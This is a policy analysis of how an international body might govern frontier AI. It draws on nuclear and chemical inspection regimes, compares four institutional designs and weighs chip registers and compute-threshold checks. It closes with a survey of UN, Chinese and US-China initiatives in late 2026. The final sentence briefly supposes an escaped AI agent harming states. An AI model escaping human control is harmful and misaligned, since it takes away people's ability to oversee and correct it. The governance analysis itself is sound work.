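The cases also show that a right to inspect is not enough. Any member of the OPCW can ask it to inspect another member at 12 hours' notice, and the other member can't refuse. No member has ever asked. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for years, but Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and their last treaty expired in February 2026. After Syria broke its obligations, the OPCW suspended some of its rights, but Russia blocked tougher action in the Security Council, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*

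A simple calculation connects inspection, benefits and punishment. Let G be what a government gains by cheating, q the chance that inspectors catch it, V the value of the benefits it would then lose, and S the cost of sanctions. Cheating does not pay if

q × (V + S) > G

Suppose G is 100, V is 150 and S is 250, in any common unit. Inspectors then need more than a 25% chance of catching the cheat. If a friendly state vetoes the sanctions, S falls to zero and the inspectors need about a 67% chance. An agency can therefore rely on weaker inspections if it controls something valuable and can withdraw it without asking the Security Council.

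### Four designs for AI

Proposals for an international AI body differ mainly in what the body would control. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify states that regulate their AI companies well enough. Certified states would restrict trade in AI with the rest. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, prefers an agency that also monitors companies and data centres directly.

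Wasil describes a joint laboratory. Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AISI, has suggested an "Island", a highly secure facility where governments would jointly do the most dangerous research. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has supported a similar idea based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States and its allies would regulate their own developers, share the benefits with states that accept limits, and use export controls to stop others from undercutting them.

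| Design | Members | Levers | Military use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of jurisdictions | Any state with good enough rules | Certifies states, not companies | Excluded | Trade limits on uncertified states |
| Joint laboratory | Governments that fund it, ideally rivals too | Does restricted research itself and shares the results | Depends on its charter | Members ban the same research elsewhere |
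| Inspection agency | States that regulate frontier models | Sets standards, inspects data centres, shares access | Not excluded, but hard to inspect | Reports violations, and members deny advanced chips |
| Allied partnership | The United States and allies, then states that accept limits | Shares models, chips or other benefits | Probably left to members | Export controls on outsiders |

A certifier that checks only a state's laws could miss what its companies do. Excluding military AI would also let governments hide a dangerous project by moving it to the defence ministry. Trager and colleagues accept the exclusion because governments would probably reject a body that looked into their armed forces. An agency can still influence governments without strong formal powers. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has no binding treaty, but governments change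 their laws to get off its list of risky jurisdictions because foreign banks avoid the countries on it. It would be much harder to put the United States or China on such a list.

A joint laboratory would reduce the race between states only if those states stopped similar research elsewhere, so it would also need inspectors. It would concentrate enormous power in one place and be a tempting target for spies. Wasil replies that the arrangement need not be permanent, and imagines it lasting 10, 30 or 50 years while researchers learn how to build very capable systems safely. CERN is a poor guide to running such a laboratory because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas the joint laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous results secret.

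The inspection agency has drawn the most criticism, and Belfield answers three objections. The first is that states don't agree about the danger. He replies that evaluations will supply evidence, and AISI's results have since done so for cyberattacks, though much less for loss of control. The second is that software is intangible. He answers that training requires chips and electricity, which are physical. The third, from some critics, is that the IAEA has been a failure. He cites assessments that it has done well at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Iran's case supports both sides, because inspectors detected violations but enforcement later collapsed.

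Belfield adapts the IAEA's mandate for his proposed agency but changes how it treats military use. The IAEA must ensure that its help is not used for military purposes, while Belfield's agency would have to ensure that nobody develops or deploys frontier AI in an "unsafe or insecure manner". An army could therefore use a model that met the safety standard. This would make it easier for the major powers to join, but the agency could not protect other states from AI weapons that met the standard.

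An allied partnership looks the easiest to start, because its members could already deny rivals the best chips. But China could reasonably see it as a cartel and would have little reason to restrain its own developers. Supporters can answer that American and Soviet leaders also began with separate alliances, and that a rival may join later if the benefits are large enough. The Fable 5 order, which cut off allied users without warning, raises an objection that is harder to answer. States might hesitate to accept permanent limits in exchange for access that one government could suddenly withdraw.

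### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, gives a pessimistic answer. Dasdan argues that every condition that helped states control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons is less favourable for AI. In Dasdan's view, AI's civilian and military uses are inseparable and verification is impossible.

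Nuclear technology did not have a clear line between peaceful and military use, as the claim about separability assumes it did. A power reactor typically runs on uranium that is about 4% fissile isotope, while a bomb needs about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 4% takes about three-quarters of the effort needed to get from natural uranium to 90%, so a country with a large stock of reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb. Röhrlich notes that most nuclear crises centred on where to draw the line, and that states settled such questions by negotiation. The 2015 deal, for example, limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%.

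Inspectors can measure uranium enrichment on a single scale, which they can't do for a model's military value. Governments might agree to forbid uranium enriched above 3.67%, but nobody has an equivalent number for a model that writes software, plans deliveries and selects targets.

As evidence, Dasdan points to the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. Within two years, both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to using thousands, despite international talks on such weapons. This shows how quickly states at war adopt a useful weapon, but not whether inspectors could check a peacetime agreement, because Russia and Ukraine had no agreement about drones and no inspectors.

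Companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled most dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s. Private ownership does not rule out international inspection, since the OPCW already inspects commercial chemical plants under laws that its members pass. Belfield thinks an AI agency could concentrate on five to ten large companies, and that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for the goods that nuclear exporters control.

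The most serious difference is that a model's weights can be copied, because the safeguards equation can't detect a copy that leaves while the original stays. Inspectors would have to prevent theft and unauthorised release, but in 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals, let alone hostile states.

### Chips, training runs or deployment

If inspectors can't account for the model, they might account for the machines that make it. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording who owns it and auditing owners at random. Random checks can be effective even when they cover few chips. If 1% of the chips on a register have disappeared, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

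1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A register can't show how owners use their chips, and inspectors won't find chips that nobody registered. China is also building its own chips. In an interview on 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this was why there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, though he thought Chinese chips were many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The register would need China's cooperation before those chips caught up.

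Inspectors could also look for large training runs. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second × efficiency × seconds)

A developer would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in regulation, in 100 days. This assumes that each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% efficiency. The chips would draw tens of megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor looks for undeclared runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with such a run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

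Better training methods would weaken this check. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, an equally capable model would need only about 1,100 chips after three years. An agency could lower its threshold, but it would then have to inspect many more companies and universities. Developers might also spread a training run over several small sites. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if either change went far enough.

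Deployment is the hardest stage to inspect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful break-in on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so a dangerous use of a finished model can be hard to distinguish from ordinary computing jobs. Military promises are also hard to check. An inspector could watch an officer approve each target in a demonstration, but the army could install different software after the inspector left. States could keep tamper-resistant logs, though few armies would show them to a rival.

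Dasdan is probably right that military use can't be verified, but goes too far in calling all verification impossible. Inspectors could limit who builds the largest models, at least while building them takes many scarce chips. They would have much less control over what governments do with the finished models, or over open-weight models.

### What exists in late 2026

No international body can license a frontier model, order a company to withdraw one or inspect a data centre to see what it is training. Existing bodies collect evidence, hold discussions or pass on warnings.

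The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The panel's job is to give every government the same evidence. Its preliminary report of 1 July says that by the time a regulator has clear evidence of a risk, it may be too late to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Days later, governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed as a discussion of how to regulate the technology.

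At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give more countries basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Together these ideas resemble a dual mandate, but the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a Romanian news report). As one reason to start with practical help, a UN official said that rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six.

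Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. In a video message to the summit, French president Emmanuel Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to enter markets (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Like Trager's design, this would enforce common rules through trade rather than the Security Council. The EU could partly do this under the AI Act, but only for its own market.

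Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. China had first proposed the organisation a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The organisation's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua mentions no power to inspect or forbid anything. The organisation could still help developing countries get access to AI, since China offers them open-source models and help in building their own capabilities. But without the United States, it could not set limits for most of the leading developers.

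The US-China dialogue, which the White House announced in September, brings together the two states whose agreement matters most (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments described it in almost the same words, but the Americans said it was about "super intelligence" and the Chinese said it was about AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

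Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He did not define "major" or explain how either government could check on the other. A 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement goes further, but it is still a promise without inspection. Wider talks are no closer to binding limits. A UN expert group in Geneva has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under a consensus rule, and in Barbados Guterres was still calling for a ban.

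Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). While he holds that view, an agency with authority over American developers has little chance. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Some of that computing power is the most obvious thing for Washington to offer in return for inspections under a nuclear-style bargain, but at present it withholds the chips to stay ahead.

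The incident channel has better prospects because neither side has to give up a model or admit an inspector. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and the IAEA passes on the warnings. The details of Trump and Xi's channel were still unsettled when they met in November (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian news report), and they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Guterres wants all countries to learn about serious incidents and near misses, but a private line between Washington and Beijing would leave out most of the states an escaped AI agent could harm.
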